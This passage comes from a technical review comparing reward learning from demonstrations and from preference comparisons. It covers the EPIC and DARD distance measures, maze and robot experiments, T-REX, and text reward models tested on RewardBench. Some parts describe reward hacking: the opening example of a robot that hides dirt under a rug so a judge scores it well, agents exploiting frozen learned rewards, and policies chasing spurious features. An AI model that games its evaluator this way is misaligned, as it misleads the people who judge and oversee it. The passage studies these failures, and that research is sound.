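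Judges may also see only part of what happened. Suppose one cleaning robot removes eight of ten patches of dirt and leaves two in view, while another removes five and pushes five under a rug. A judge watching the videos will prefer the second robot, and collecting more comparisons will only reinforce the mistake. Training makes this worse, because it favours behaviour that the reward model scores highly, and hiding dirt is easier than removing it. Demonstrations have the opposite weakness, because the demonstrator may have seen something the learner can't. If a driver brakes for a child whom the car's camera missed, the learner may infer that the driver prefers to brake on empty roads.

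A judge can mislead the learner without making any mistake. In the two-room task, suppose the person has reward A (being in room X) but judges by regret, as Knox and colleagues propose. This person prefers the complete run to X 80% of the time but is indifferent between fragments that begin inside the rooms. Someone with reward B (using the left-hand door) who judged by summed reward would give exactly the same answers. A learner that assumes summed reward will therefore assign high probability to B, even though the fragments were supposed to distinguish A from B.

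False beliefs can affect both demonstrations and preferences. Someone who underestimates how slippery ice is will drive too fast in a demonstration, and may also prefer a clip of fast driving that ends before the car skids. A judge who sees the skid can correct their view, but a demonstration in which the car doesn't skid shows no sign of the mistake.

Poor execution mainly affects demonstrations. The people who crashed in Lunar Lander could probably still have recognised a good landing. With demonstrations, the learner also has to guess which options the person considered. A driver who takes the long way round may dislike the shortcut or may not know about it. Freedman and colleagues studied wrong guesses of this kind, and Skalse and Abate report that they can be catastrophic for the inferred reward. In a comparison, both options are on the screen, so the learner at least knows what the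 person was choosing between.

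## Which does better in control and robotics when both are tested?

In the few experiments that tested both kinds of reward in the same way, rewards learned with the help of comparisons did better, sometimes by a wide margin. They were usually also learned from more data, or from data on more kinds of behaviour, so part of the margin may come from the data rather than the method.

The most direct test is by Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. They trained both kinds of reward for the same maze, measured how far each was from the true reward, and then trained new policies on them.

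### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Researchers usually judge a learned reward by training a policy on it and measuring how much true reward the policy earns. Gleave and colleagues point out that this test can make a good reward look bad if the training algorithm fails to optimise it, or hide a bad reward's mistakes if they don't matter in the test environment. Suppose a user likes A best, then B, then C, and the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent correctly goes to A, but if someone blocks the way to A, it goes to C, the user's last choice.

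Their alternative is the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two rewards without training a policy. EPIC has to ignore potential shaping and the overall scale of the reward, because neither affects the best policy under any dynamics. The calculation has three steps, in which a "move" means a state, an action and the next state:

1. Choose a *coverage distribution*, which gives the moves on which to compare the rewards and how much each one counts.
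2. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes any shaping:

   C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward over all moves)

The averages use random actions and random next states. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two standard forms over the coverage distribution.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. Step 2 works because a higher potential in state s lowers every reward for leaving s by the same amount. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s therefore cancels that change, and the term for s′ likewise cancels the change due to the potential in s′.

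If the start, the two rooms and the end of the two-room task are four equally likely states, with two equally likely actions and no discounting, the standard form of reward A (1.386 for being in X) is 1.386 for moving into X, minus a constant. The shaped version of A has the same standard form, so its distance from A is 0. Reward B (1.386 for using the left-hand door) is 0.30 from A over the four moves that are possible in the original building. Adding the two moves that swapping the corridors makes possible raises the distance to 0.71. EPIC can therefore detect a difference that matters only in the changed building, provided that the coverage distribution includes the new moves.

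Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much true reward an agent can lose, even under new dynamics:

loss ≤ 16K × (typical size of the true reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

K measures how much more often the best policies make any particular move than the coverage distribution does. The guarantee is loose. In a grid with 16 states and 4 actions, covering every conceivable move equally ensures only that K is at most 1,024. With K that large and rewards of similar size everywhere, the bound rules nothing out unless the distance is below about 0.0001. A large distance doesn't guarantee a worse policy either, because a badly wrong reward does no harm where actions have no effect.

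### Both kinds of reward in one maze

Gleave and colleagues reused the maze from Fu and colleagues' AIRL experiments. The agent has to get round a wall that moves between training and testing. They learned four rewards. Two came from AIRL, one from comparisons of five-step fragments, and one from regression, which fits a network directly to the true reward of each step. Simulated experts and raters supplied all the data. The table gives each reward's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, and the average true return (higher is better) of nine new policies trained on that reward in each of the training and test mazes.

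| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture of both | Return, training maze | Return, changed maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.06 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, state-only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

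On random behaviour, after correcting for shaping, the preference reward has a correlation of 0.99 with the true reward (equivalent to its distance of 0.07). The correlation is about 0.35 for the state-only AIRL reward and about −0.2 for the action-dependent AIRL reward, which therefore tends to be higher where the true reward is lower.

The rewards AIRL recovered had already failed in the training maze, before the wall moved. The policies that AIRL trained alongside its rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 there, about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on the finished rewards scored −27.3 and −30.7. The table is therefore strong evidence about whether the rewards can train new policies. It is only weak evidence about transfer, because a reward that can't train a new policy in its original maze is unlikely to do so in a changed one.

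In the changed maze, policies trained on the preference reward earned higher returns than those trained on the true reward, and their 95% intervals don't overlap. The preference reward can't describe the task better than the true reward does, so it was probably easier to learn from, and the policies trained on the true reward probably hadn't reached their best performance.

AIRL failed here, but Fu and colleagues succeeded with it in the same changed maze, using a state-only reward. This suggests that AIRL is sensitive to details of its training, as Zhang and colleagues also found. Gleave and colleagues tuned the settings of the preference method but used an existing AIRL implementation with mostly default settings. However, they kept the best of five AIRL runs, which favours AIRL. They also stress that they aimed to evaluate distance measures, not methods of learning rewards.

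The difference in data is a bigger problem for the comparison. AIRL received 100,000 steps of expert behaviour. The preference model trained on 5 million steps of labelled behaviour, which is roughly half a million comparisons if every step belonged to one fragment of a pair, more than any person would answer. Each batch also used fresh fragments from the kinds of behaviour on which the distance was later measured, so the preference model's test closely resembled its training.

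The preference reward lost much of its lead on less familiar moves. Gleave and colleagues also measured the distances on states and next states drawn independently at random, which makes most moves physically impossible. The preference reward's distance was then 0.43 and the state-only AIRL reward's was 0.54. On behaviour confined to a small area away from the goal, the distance was 0.46 for the preference reward, 0.56 for the action-dependent AIRL reward, and 0.71 for the regression reward, which was usually the most accurate.

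A reward designed to make the measures fail shows why coverage matters. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one spot behind the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. Random and expert behaviour rarely reach that spot, so the distance from the true reward was only 0.02 on random behaviour and almost zero on expert behaviour. But new policies trained on this reward scored about −30. The distance rose to 0.40 on mixed behaviour, which got round the wall and then wandered.

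### Scoring moves that can't happen

Step 2 of EPIC pairs states with random next states, so a reward network has to score moves that were not in its training data. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The network's output for such a move is arbitrary, and EPIC averages it into the standard form of every other move.

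Their *dynamics-aware reward distance* (DARD) keeps the same steps but takes the next states from a model of the dynamics, so the network scores only moves that are possible or nearly so. Wulfe and colleagues compared the two measures in two tasks: an agent avoiding bouncing balls and a simulated robot arm reaching for a target. The distances below are for random behaviour.

| Task | Reward | EPIC distance | DARD distance | True return |
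|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing balls | True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 9.6 |
| | Regression | 0.69 | 0.03 | 12.0 |
| | Preferences | 0.70 | 0.11 | 10.8 |
| Robot arm | True reward | 0.00 | 0.00 | 82.4 |
| | Regression | 0.18 | 0.05 | 82.3 |
| | Preferences | 0.17 | 0.06 | 32.8 |

In the first task, both learned rewards are almost as far from the true reward under EPIC as an unrelated reward is, but policies trained on them did better than policies trained on the true reward. The researchers had fitted the networks to a shaped version of the true reward, which can be easier to optimise. For the arm, the preference reward is slightly closer to the true reward under EPIC than the regression reward is, but policies trained on it earned less than half as much as those trained on the regression reward. DARD ranks the learned rewards correctly in both tasks.

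This casts some doubt on EPIC distances for learned rewards, but not much on the maze result. The true reward in the maze doesn't depend on the next state, so the networks fitted to it mostly ignored the next state and impossible moves had little effect. The poor returns of the policies trained on AIRL's rewards don't depend on either measure. DARD also works badly in that maze, because neighbouring moves have almost the same reward and small errors in the network outweigh the real differences. In a repeat of the experiment, the DARD distance between a regression reward and the true reward was 0.20, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. Making each time step five times longer reduced the DARD distance to 0.016.

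Wulfe and colleagues didn't test a reward recovered from demonstrations, so their results don't favour either kind of reward. But on the robot arm, new policies trained on the preference reward earned only 40% of what training on the true reward produced, even though the preference reward was learned from simulated answers without human error.

DARD also assumes that the dynamics will stay roughly the same after training, which is a drawback for transfer. A new environment may allow the moves that DARD leaves out, which are the ones where a learned reward is least reliable.

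### People teaching a real robot

All the data in those experiments came from simulations. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, had 15 people train a Fetch robot, which has a seven-jointed arm. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) reports the same study with further experiments. The robot had to bring its hand as close as possible to a goal while avoiding a block and staying low over the table. The reward was a weighted sum of three known features, one for each aim.

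Each participant taught the robot in two ways. For Bayesian IRL, they gave five demonstrations by steering the arm with a keyboard. For the researchers' own method, DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions about which of two movements they preferred. The researchers chose these amounts because, in tests with a simulated person, the learned reward converged about equally well with either. They then trained a policy on each reward in simulation and ran it on the real robot, with the block in a different place than during teaching.

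Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred to use DemPref in future (p = 0.0201 for both). They didn't find it significantly easier to use (p = 0.297). Several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each question, which totals 11 minutes over the session.

The robot trained by IRL did surprisingly badly, and often didn't try to reach the goal. Palan and colleagues found that IRL had in several cases put too much weight on avoiding the block. Suppose reaching the goal earns 5 points, and passing the block loses 1 point in the training layout and 3 in a test layout where the block is closer. If the learner doubles the weight on the block, the penalties become 2 and 6. The arm still reaches for the goal in training, but in the test it stays where it is, because the penalty is now larger than the reward. Asking a person whether the arm should pass near the block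 or give up on the goal would expose the error, while more demonstrations in the training layout might not.

The formula that both papers give for learning from demonstrations may be part of the problem, because it leaves out Z, the sum that maximum-entropy IRL uses to compare the demonstrated path with its alternatives. Without Z, the formula favors weights that reward any feature that is large in the demonstration, even if that feature would be just as large on every other path. If every reasonable path during teaching was far from the block, a learner using this formula would infer that the person cared a lot about staying away from it.

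The study also doesn't compare demonstrations with preferences alone, since DemPref uses both. Many participants struggled with the keyboard, which probably hurt IRL more because it learned from five demonstrations and DemPref used only one. Bıyık and colleagues suggest that preference methods may be more robust to poor features and to a lack of variety in training, but say a rigorous test was beyond the scope of the paper. They expect that better features and more varied training layouts would have solved IRL's problem.

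### What a demonstration adds to comparisons

A comparison conveys at most one bit of information, so 15 answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, possible rewards. That may be enough to fine-tune three weights, but it makes learning from scratch slow. Bıyık and colleagues simulated people with known rewards to measure how much a demonstration helps. With one demonstration, ten questions were enough to estimate the true weights as closely as 30 questions without one in a driving task, 35 in Lunar Lander and 20 in the Fetch task.

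More demonstrations weren't always better. In the Fetch task, starting with three gave worse results than starting with one, though still better than starting with none. Good demonstrations are harder to produce in that task, and several poor ones lead the learner to assign high probability to the wrong weights, which the questions then have to correct. Bıyık and colleagues also prove that collecting demonstrations before asking questions is more informative than the reverse, because the learner can use the demonstrations to choose better questions.

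Some questions that the algorithm scores as informative are useless because people can't answer them reliably. For example, if it is uncertain how fast a car should merge, the algorithm might have a person choose between 24.9 and 25.1 miles per hour. Bıyık and colleagues therefore changed their algorithm to pick questions that people can probably answer. This version learned faster in simulation, and participants found its questions easier.

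Even skilled demonstrators may not want a robot to act as they do. Palan and colleagues cite research in which people wanted an autonomous car to drive less aggressively than they did themselves. IRL would learn from their driving a reward for more aggressive driving than they want, whereas comparisons let them judge how the car should drive. But combining demonstrations and comparisons doesn't guarantee a robust reward. Ibarz and colleagues found that new Atari agents exploited frozen rewards learned from both.

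### Doing better than the demonstrator

Most IRL methods look for a reward that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal, so poor demonstrations lead to poor behaviour. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, avoid this by asking which demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, has two steps:

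1. Rank the demonstrations from worst to best, and train a network to give higher-ranked runs a higher total reward, using the Bradley–Terry formula.
2. Freeze the reward and train a policy on it.

Suppose a robot makes three runs at average speeds of 1, 2 and 3 metres per second. Feature matching aims for the average of the demonstrations, 2 metres per second. If the learner runs faster than that, maximum-entropy IRL lowers the reward for speed. A person who ranks the three runs by speed instead tells the learner that faster is better. The simplest reward that fits this ranking keeps rising with speed, so a policy trained on it will try to run at 4 metres per second or more. A single strict ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

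Brown and colleagues tested T-REX on simulated robots that had to run forwards as fast as possible. The demonstrations came from a policy early in its training, and in the hardest tests T-REX received only the nine worst runs for the half-cheetah and the hopper. Nine runs give only 36 pairs, so the researchers made 5,000 training pairs from random 50-step fragments and labelled each pair according to which fragment came from the higher-ranked run. Some labels were wrong, because a bad run can contain a good stretch, but the large number of pairs compensated for this. The final reward was the average of five networks plus a standard hand-written penalty for using too much force, which didn't make the robots move forwards on its own.

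Across the simulated robots and a set of Atari games, T-REX often scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration, and on several tasks it outperformed leading imitation and IRL methods. It also tolerated substantial errors in the ranking. In some experiments nobody ranked the demonstrations, and the ranking instead came from the order in which a learner produced them, on the assumption that later attempts were better.

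These tests are evidence of real robustness because the policy had to learn from a frozen reward and go beyond the behaviour in the data. But the tasks suited the method. In a race, a reward that keeps rising with speed is correct. If the robot were carrying a full cup of coffee, 3 metres per second might already be close to the best speed, and the three ranked runs would not show that. The poor demonstrations also put ordinary IRL at a disadvantage. IRL can sometimes beat its demonstrator without rankings. Brown and colleagues mention a proof by Syed and Schapire (2008) that this is possible if the learner already knows which features are good and which are bad.

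Brown and colleagues also cite Atari tests by Tucker and colleagues (2018), in which leading IRL methods failed even with near-optimal demonstrations and extensive tuning. Christiano and colleagues had already trained agents to play Atari games from comparisons, but their method needed thousands of human answers during training. T-REX needs only an initial ranking, so more human work can't be the only reason it beats IRL on Atari.

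### When preferences reward the wrong thing

A reward model trained on comparisons can still learn the wrong feature. In *reward confusion*, the model relies on a feature that merely correlates with success in the training data. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) illustrates the general problem with CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right during training. An agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, and nothing in the training levels reveals the mistake.

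Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this kind of failure systematically in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They found that irrelevant input features, errors in the stated preferences, and inputs that capture only part of the state can all make it worse. These conditions are common in robotics. A camera image contains many irrelevant details, people make mistakes, and an object's weight doesn't show in a picture. Errors in the preferences probably do harm because a flexible network can use irrelevant details to fit answers that the true reward doesn't explain.

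Tien and colleagues also describe how optimising such a reward moves the policy away from the behaviour in the training data, where the irrelevant feature and the true reward went together, and towards behaviour that has only the feature. The learned reward rises while the true reward stays low. Testing the learned reward on held-out comparisons wouldn't reveal the problem in advance if they came from the same kind of behaviour as the training data.

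Demonstrations from the same CoinRun levels would have the same flaw, since every expert runs to the right. Comparisons make the flaw easier to fix once somebody suspects it, because a rater can compare a run that stops at the coin with one that runs past it, which no expert would demonstrate. But somebody has to think to ask for that comparison, or the agent has to make the mistake while a person is still watching.

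## How well do rewards recovered from example answers judge text?

Researchers have turned demonstrations (example answers to prompts) into rewards in three ways: by computing a reward from a trained model's token probabilities, by training a discriminator to tell better answers from worse ones, and by fitting one reward to both demonstrations and comparisons. In the most direct test, a reward learned from demonstrations picked good answers about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. But the test used small models, and the model that judged the answers had also written the demonstrations.

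### Text as a decision process

When a language model answers a question, the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. Asked for the colour of the sky, the model might add "The", then "colour", and continue until it picks a special token that ends the answer. It chooses each token from a large vocabulary, which in Meta's Llama 3 contains 128,000 tokens (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*).

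Text generation has every part of a reinforcement learning problem except the reward. In their 2025 survey, Sun and van der Schaar point out that writing has no built-in measure of success, such as winning a game. People usually judge complete answers, so a learned reward is typically zero for every token except the last.

This setting removes some of the ambiguities IRL has elsewhere. The dynamics are known and fixed, and chance can't hide part of the reward, as traffic did for the van driver. Text also forms a tree, as Zeng and colleagues mention, because each state contains all the tokens that led to it. This is like the two-room building if the room always included a record of the door and nobody could swap the corridors.

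As in other tasks, demonstrations leave it unclear which token earns the reward and what the reward's zero point and scale are. If most people complete "The sky is" with "blue", the reward could belong to that word or to whichever token follows it, which matters to a developer who scores unfinished text. *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) shows that demonstrations determine the rewards only once somebody fixes the reward of one answer. A developer can therefore use the scores to rank answers to the same prompt, but can't safely compare them across prompts or block every answer below a fixed score.

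The designer also has to choose the discount factor, γ. Sun and van der Schaar explain that without discounting, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is worth as much as a correct answer of 300, while discounting favours shorter answers. At γ = 0.99, with the reward given at the end, a correct answer of 100 tokens is worth more than seven times as much as a correct answer of 300.

Answers that nobody wrote are a bigger practical problem. For a fixed list of possible answers, Li, Zeng and colleagues derive

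reward of an answer − reward of a reference answer = temperature × log(count of the answer / count of the reference)

where the counts come from the demonstrations. An answer with a count of zero gets a reward of minus infinity. With 128,000 tokens, there are already about 16 billion possible answers of two tokens, so almost every answer has a count of zero. A neural network avoids the infinite penalties by generalising from similar answers. The quality of the reward then depends mostly on how well the network generalises.

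### Reading a reward from token probabilities

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that every language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward. Their argument has four steps:

1. Before choosing a token, the model gives every possible token a score, known as a logit. It turns these scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their sum.
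2. One offline IRL method, inverse soft Q-learning, looks for a value Q(s, a) for each action that makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible, using the same formula for the probabilities.
3. Training on the next token and this form of IRL therefore have the same objective, and the model's logits are a solution to both.
4. Subtracting the value of the next state from Q(s, a) leaves the reward for that step.

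The result is

r(s, a) = α log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

where α is the temperature and V(s) is the value of a state, which the learner computes from the logits. This has the same form as the general solution of Cao and colleagues, without discounting. It is the reward that restates the old policy, plus potential shaping. Even V is partly arbitrary, because adding the same number to all the logits in a state changes V but leaves the probabilities as they were.

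Over a complete answer, the values cancel except for the prompt's:

reward of an answer = α log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

This reward ranks answers to a prompt by how likely the model is to write them. It needs no comparisons and no further training. Li, Xu and colleagues explain that an answer gets a higher reward if it occurs often in the training data. Popular misconceptions also occur often, so they can get high rewards too.

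The ranking also depends on length. Suppose one answer has 10 tokens, each with a probability of 50%, and another has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 60%. Their log-probabilities are −6.9 and −10.2, so the longer answer gets the lower reward, although each of its tokens was more probable. With α = 1, the Bradley–Terry model would give the shorter answer a 96% chance of being preferred.

Li, Xu and colleagues accept that nobody can recover the true reward this way, even with perfect knowledge of the expert's policy. They instead bound the error in predicted preferences between two answers of H tokens:

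error in the predicted preference ≤ αHε / 2

Here ε is the largest error in the model's log-probability for any token in any state. The bound assumes that the expert chooses tokens by the noisy rule of maximum-entropy IRL. It is also loose, since for answers of 100 tokens and α = 1, an ε of 0.02 allows an error of 1, the largest possible. The real ε is likely to be far higher than 0.02 because it also covers text that was not in the model's training data.

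The theory therefore doesn't establish how accurate these rewards are, and the experimental results are mixed. Li, Xu and colleagues report that their reward outperforms the usual way of asking a language model to judge answers and can also beat reward models trained on human-labelled data. However, their definition is broad enough to include asking a model "Is the answer correct?" and using the log-probability of "Yes" as the reward. A model can score a correct answer highly this way even if it would be unlikely to write that answer.

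Evidence about rewards computed from an answer's own tokens is less encouraging. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* compares these implicit rewards with explicit reward models, which add a layer that converts the language model's internal representation of the text into a score. Even when both kinds are trained from the same language model, on the same data and with the same objective, the implicit rewards tend to generalise worse, especially to inputs unlike the training data, because they rely more on superficial cues from individual tokens. This might happen because a good paraphrase keeps an answer's meaning but replaces most of the tokens whose probabilities make up the score.

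### Training a discriminator on answers

An explicit reward can also come from demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, train a discriminator D to estimate the probability that an answer came from the demonstrator and not from the model. The reward for a complete answer is

r(answer) = log D − log(1 − D)

With the best possible discriminator, the reward is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the demonstrator's probability of writing the answer to the model's. If the demonstrator is four times as likely as the model to write it, the reward is ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

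Supervised fine-tuning uses the same demonstrations, but it penalises a model for giving a low probability to any answer in the data, so the model spreads its probability widely to cover all the answers. Training with a discriminator can also penalise the model for writing things that the demonstrator wouldn't. This should help most when a prompt has many good answers and a small model can't imitate them all.

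Sun and van der Schaar train the discriminator once and freeze it. They consider adversarial training, which would keep updating the discriminator as the model improves, too unstable and compute-intensive for language models. They expect the frozen discriminator's scores to remain useful for answers somewhat better than those in its training data, an idea they credit to earlier IRL research, including T-REX.

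### Learning who wrote the answer

A discriminator can tell demonstrations from the learner's answers without learning anything about quality. Demonstrations written by people or a stronger model will differ from those answers in many ways, such as verb choice and formatting. Sun and van der Schaar warn that these differences can dominate the reward.

Suppose the demonstrator puts a bulleted list in 90% of its answers and the model does so in 5%. Also suppose that 80% of the demonstrator's answers are good, compared with 50% of the model's, and that lists have nothing to do with quality. A perfect discriminator then gives these rewards:

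| Answer | From the format | From the quality | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, with a list | 2.89 | 0.47 | 3.36 |
| Poor, with a list | 2.89 | −0.92 | 1.97 |
| Good, without a list | −2.25 | 0.47 | −1.78 |
| Poor, without a list | −2.25 | −0.92 | −3.17 |

A poor answer with a list scores almost 4 points higher than a good answer without one. A list is much better evidence of who wrote the answer than quality is, so the discriminator is doing its task correctly, and more demonstrations from the same source wouldn't help.

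Sun and van der Schaar propose training the discriminator on different examples. They first fine-tune the model on the demonstrations. They then train the discriminator to distinguish the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's, without using the demonstrations as training examples. The table compares this with the alternatives.

| Answers marked as worse | Answers marked as better | Difference between the sources |
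|---|---|---|
| Original model's | Demonstrations | High |
| Fine-tuned model's | Demonstrations | Higher |
| Original model's | Fine-tuned model's | Low |
| Those a judge rejected | Those a judge preferred | None, if one model wrote both |

The second row is the riskiest because fine-tuning has already narrowed the gap in quality, so the discriminator must rely mostly on style. The last row shows an advantage of comparisons. When the same model writes both answers, authorship can't explain the judge's choice.

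The proposal reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because fine-tuning teaches style as well as quality. Suppose the fine-tuned model in the example uses lists in 60% of its answers and 70% of its answers are good. A list then adds 3.35 to the reward, while good quality adds only 0.85. Comparing two versions of one model removes the differences that the model can't learn to imitate, but it doesn't remove habits that are easy to copy, such as using lists.

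Another option is to limit the discriminator's inputs. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal, 2026) gives it only a small set of features that describe the whole response. If those features don't include formatting, the discriminator can't reward a list directly, although it could still reward a feature that tends to accompany lists.

### Picking the best of several answers

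Sun and van der Schaar tested their rewards by *best-of-N* selection, in which the model writes N answers to a prompt and the one with the highest reward is kept. The model needs no further training, so differences in the results come mainly from the reward.

The experiments used two sets of prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, one for harmlessness and one for helpfulness. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations, about 25,600 for harmlessness and 42,700 for helpfulness. The model was GPT-2 for harmlessness and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma for helpfulness. The preference reward model learned from the dataset's own comparisons.

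The first evaluation used scores from publicly available reward models. On these scores, the discriminator trained on answers from the original and fine-tuned models did better than both versions trained directly on the demonstrations, as expected from the argument about authorship. It also matched or beat the preference reward model.

As a second judge, GPT-4 compared the selected answers in pairs. "Unselected" in the table means the fine-tuned model without best-of-N selection. The standard errors are at most 1.8 percentage points.

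| Task | Comparison | First wins | Tie | Second wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Discriminator against preference model | 42.2% | 35.1% | 22.7% |
| | Discriminator against unselected | 67.7% | 14.7% | 17.6% |
| | Preference model against unselected | 48.6% | 26.0% | 25.4% |
| Helpfulness | Discriminator against preference model | 31.8% | 29.8% | 38.3% |
| | Discriminator against unselected | 93.2% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
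| | Preference model against unselected | 94.3% | 3.6% | 2.1% |

The discriminator did clearly better than the preference-trained reward model on harmlessness and slightly worse on helpfulness. For helpfulness, using either reward to select answers mattered much more than which one was used. These results suggest that demonstrations, not only comparisons, can produce a useful reward for text.

But these results don't show that the two kinds of reward are equally good in general. GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and judged the results, so a reward that had partly learned to recognise GPT-4's style could have benefited from the judge favouring that style. The public reward models are a useful check on this, but they are also learned and may share some of the same preferences.

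The training data also favoured the discriminator, because it included answers from the fine-tuned model whose answers the discriminator later ranked. The preference reward model had learned from comparisons of answers by other models, which Li, Zeng and colleagues describe as having 52 billion parameters, far more than GPT-2 or the version of Gemma in this test. Comparisons of the small models' own answers might have produced a better preference model.

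### Fitting one reward to both kinds of data

A developer with demonstrations and comparisons doesn't have to choose between them. Standard RLHF uses the demonstrations to fine-tune the model and the comparisons to train the reward. Li, Zeng and colleagues instead use both to train the reward, in a method that they call Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF). It repeats three steps:

1. Improve the policy on the current reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.
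2. Take a demonstration, an answer from the current policy, and a comparison.
3. Adjust the reward to raise the demonstration's score and lower the policy's, and to raise the preferred answer's score and lower the rejected one's.

A weight sets how much the demonstrations influence training. A comparison has more influence when the current reward predicts it badly. The reward training is the same as in RLHF if the demonstrations are removed, and the method becomes maximum-entropy IRL with a neural network and a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point if the comparisons are removed instead.

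Li, Zeng and colleagues expect the joint reward to be more reliable when one kind of data is scarce. Applying their formulas to a case with only two possible answers, X and Y, shows why. Suppose 80 of 100 demonstrations are X, but there are only four comparisons, three of which favour Y. The table uses a temperature of 1 and weights every demonstration and comparison equally.

| Method | Reward of X minus reward of Y | Resulting share of X |
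|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 1.39 | 80% |
| Comparisons only | −1.10 | 25% |
| Standard RLHF | 0.29 | 57% |
| Joint fit | 1.26 | 78% |

In RLHF, the final policy behaves as if it had added the reward implicit in the demonstrations to the reward learned from the comparisons, regardless of how much data each came from. Four noisy comparisons can therefore cancel most of the evidence from 100 demonstrations. Fitting one reward jointly to both datasets pools the data, so four comparisons count for about as much as four demonstrations.

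Pooling is right if the people who write answers and the people who judge them want the same thing and make errors at the same rate. It can do harm if people judge better than they write. Suppose 80 of the 100 writers repeat a common mistake, and the three judges who prefer the other answer have noticed it. The joint reward then keeps the mistake, while RLHF partly corrects it. A large weight on demonstrations therefore loses some of the benefit of having people judge answers they couldn't have written.

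### Accuracy on RewardBench

RewardBench is a collection of prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. A reward model's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it scores the better answer higher, so random guessing would average 50%. Zeng and colleagues present two comparisons on this benchmark, both using a version of Mistral-7B already fine-tuned on demonstrations.

The first comparison used only demonstrations, taken from the UltraChat dataset. In each round of IRL, the reward model learned to score the demonstrations above the current policy's answers, and the policy then trained on the new reward. The final reward model was more accurate than both the log-probability that the fine-tuned model gives to an answer and the implicit reward from self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), which trains a model to favour demonstrations over its own earlier answers. SPIN's implicit reward is the logarithm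 of the factor by which training raised an answer's probability.

Neither baseline was a preference reward model, so the result doesn't show that IRL can match one. Both baselines also computed the reward from token probabilities, while the IRL reward was an explicit model. Explicit models tend to generalise better even with the same training data, so the form of the reward may explain part of the gain. A fairer baseline would be another explicit model, trained once on demonstrations paired with the starting model's answers, to show whether repeated rounds of IRL add anything.

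The IRL reward also learned from the pairing that *Inverse-RLignment* describes as riskiest, in which demonstrations are compared with answers from a fine-tuned model. Its good result on RewardBench suggests that it learned more than the style of the demonstrations' author, but doesn't prove it. If the better answers in a benchmark tend to come from stronger models, a reward that recognises the style of strong models will also score well.

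The second comparison does include preference reward models. Three rewards started from the same fine-tuned Mistral model:

- A standard Bradley–Terry reward model learned from 61,100 comparisons in the UltraFeedback dataset.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, provided an implicit reward from the same data.
- AIHF's reward model learned from those comparisons and from about 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations, each paired with a worse answer from the starting model.

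| Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (comparisons) | about 37% | 55.9% | 64.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Bradley–Terry (comparisons) | 95.1% | 56.6% | 63.7% | 69.2% | 71.2% |
| AIHF (comparisons and demonstrations) | 94.4% | 55.4% | 64.0% | 76.8% | 72.6% |

(The DPO figure for Chat follows from its average and its other three scores.)

Adding demonstrations raised the average by only 1.5 points. Almost all of the gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by 7.5 points. Accuracy fell slightly in both chat categories. Li, Zeng and colleagues, who first published these figures, call the improvement significant, especially for reasoning. That seems fair for reasoning, but the other categories benefited little from the more than 200,000 extra examples.

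The gap between the two rewards learned only from comparisons, DPO's implicit reward and the Bradley–Terry model, is much larger, at 20 points. Both had the same data and starting model, yet DPO's reward was barely better than guessing on average. At least in this test, how the developers represented the reward mattered far more than whether they added demonstrations.

The word "human" in these methods' names is also a little misleading. According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in UltraFeedback, and a commercial language model generated the UltraChat dialogues. The comparison is therefore between two ways of learning from other AI systems. Human writers and judges would make different mistakes, so using them could change which type of data is more useful.

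Neither comparison tests an explicit reward learned only from demonstrations against one learned only from preferences. AIHF can't provide that test because it uses both kinds of data.

### When the true reward is known

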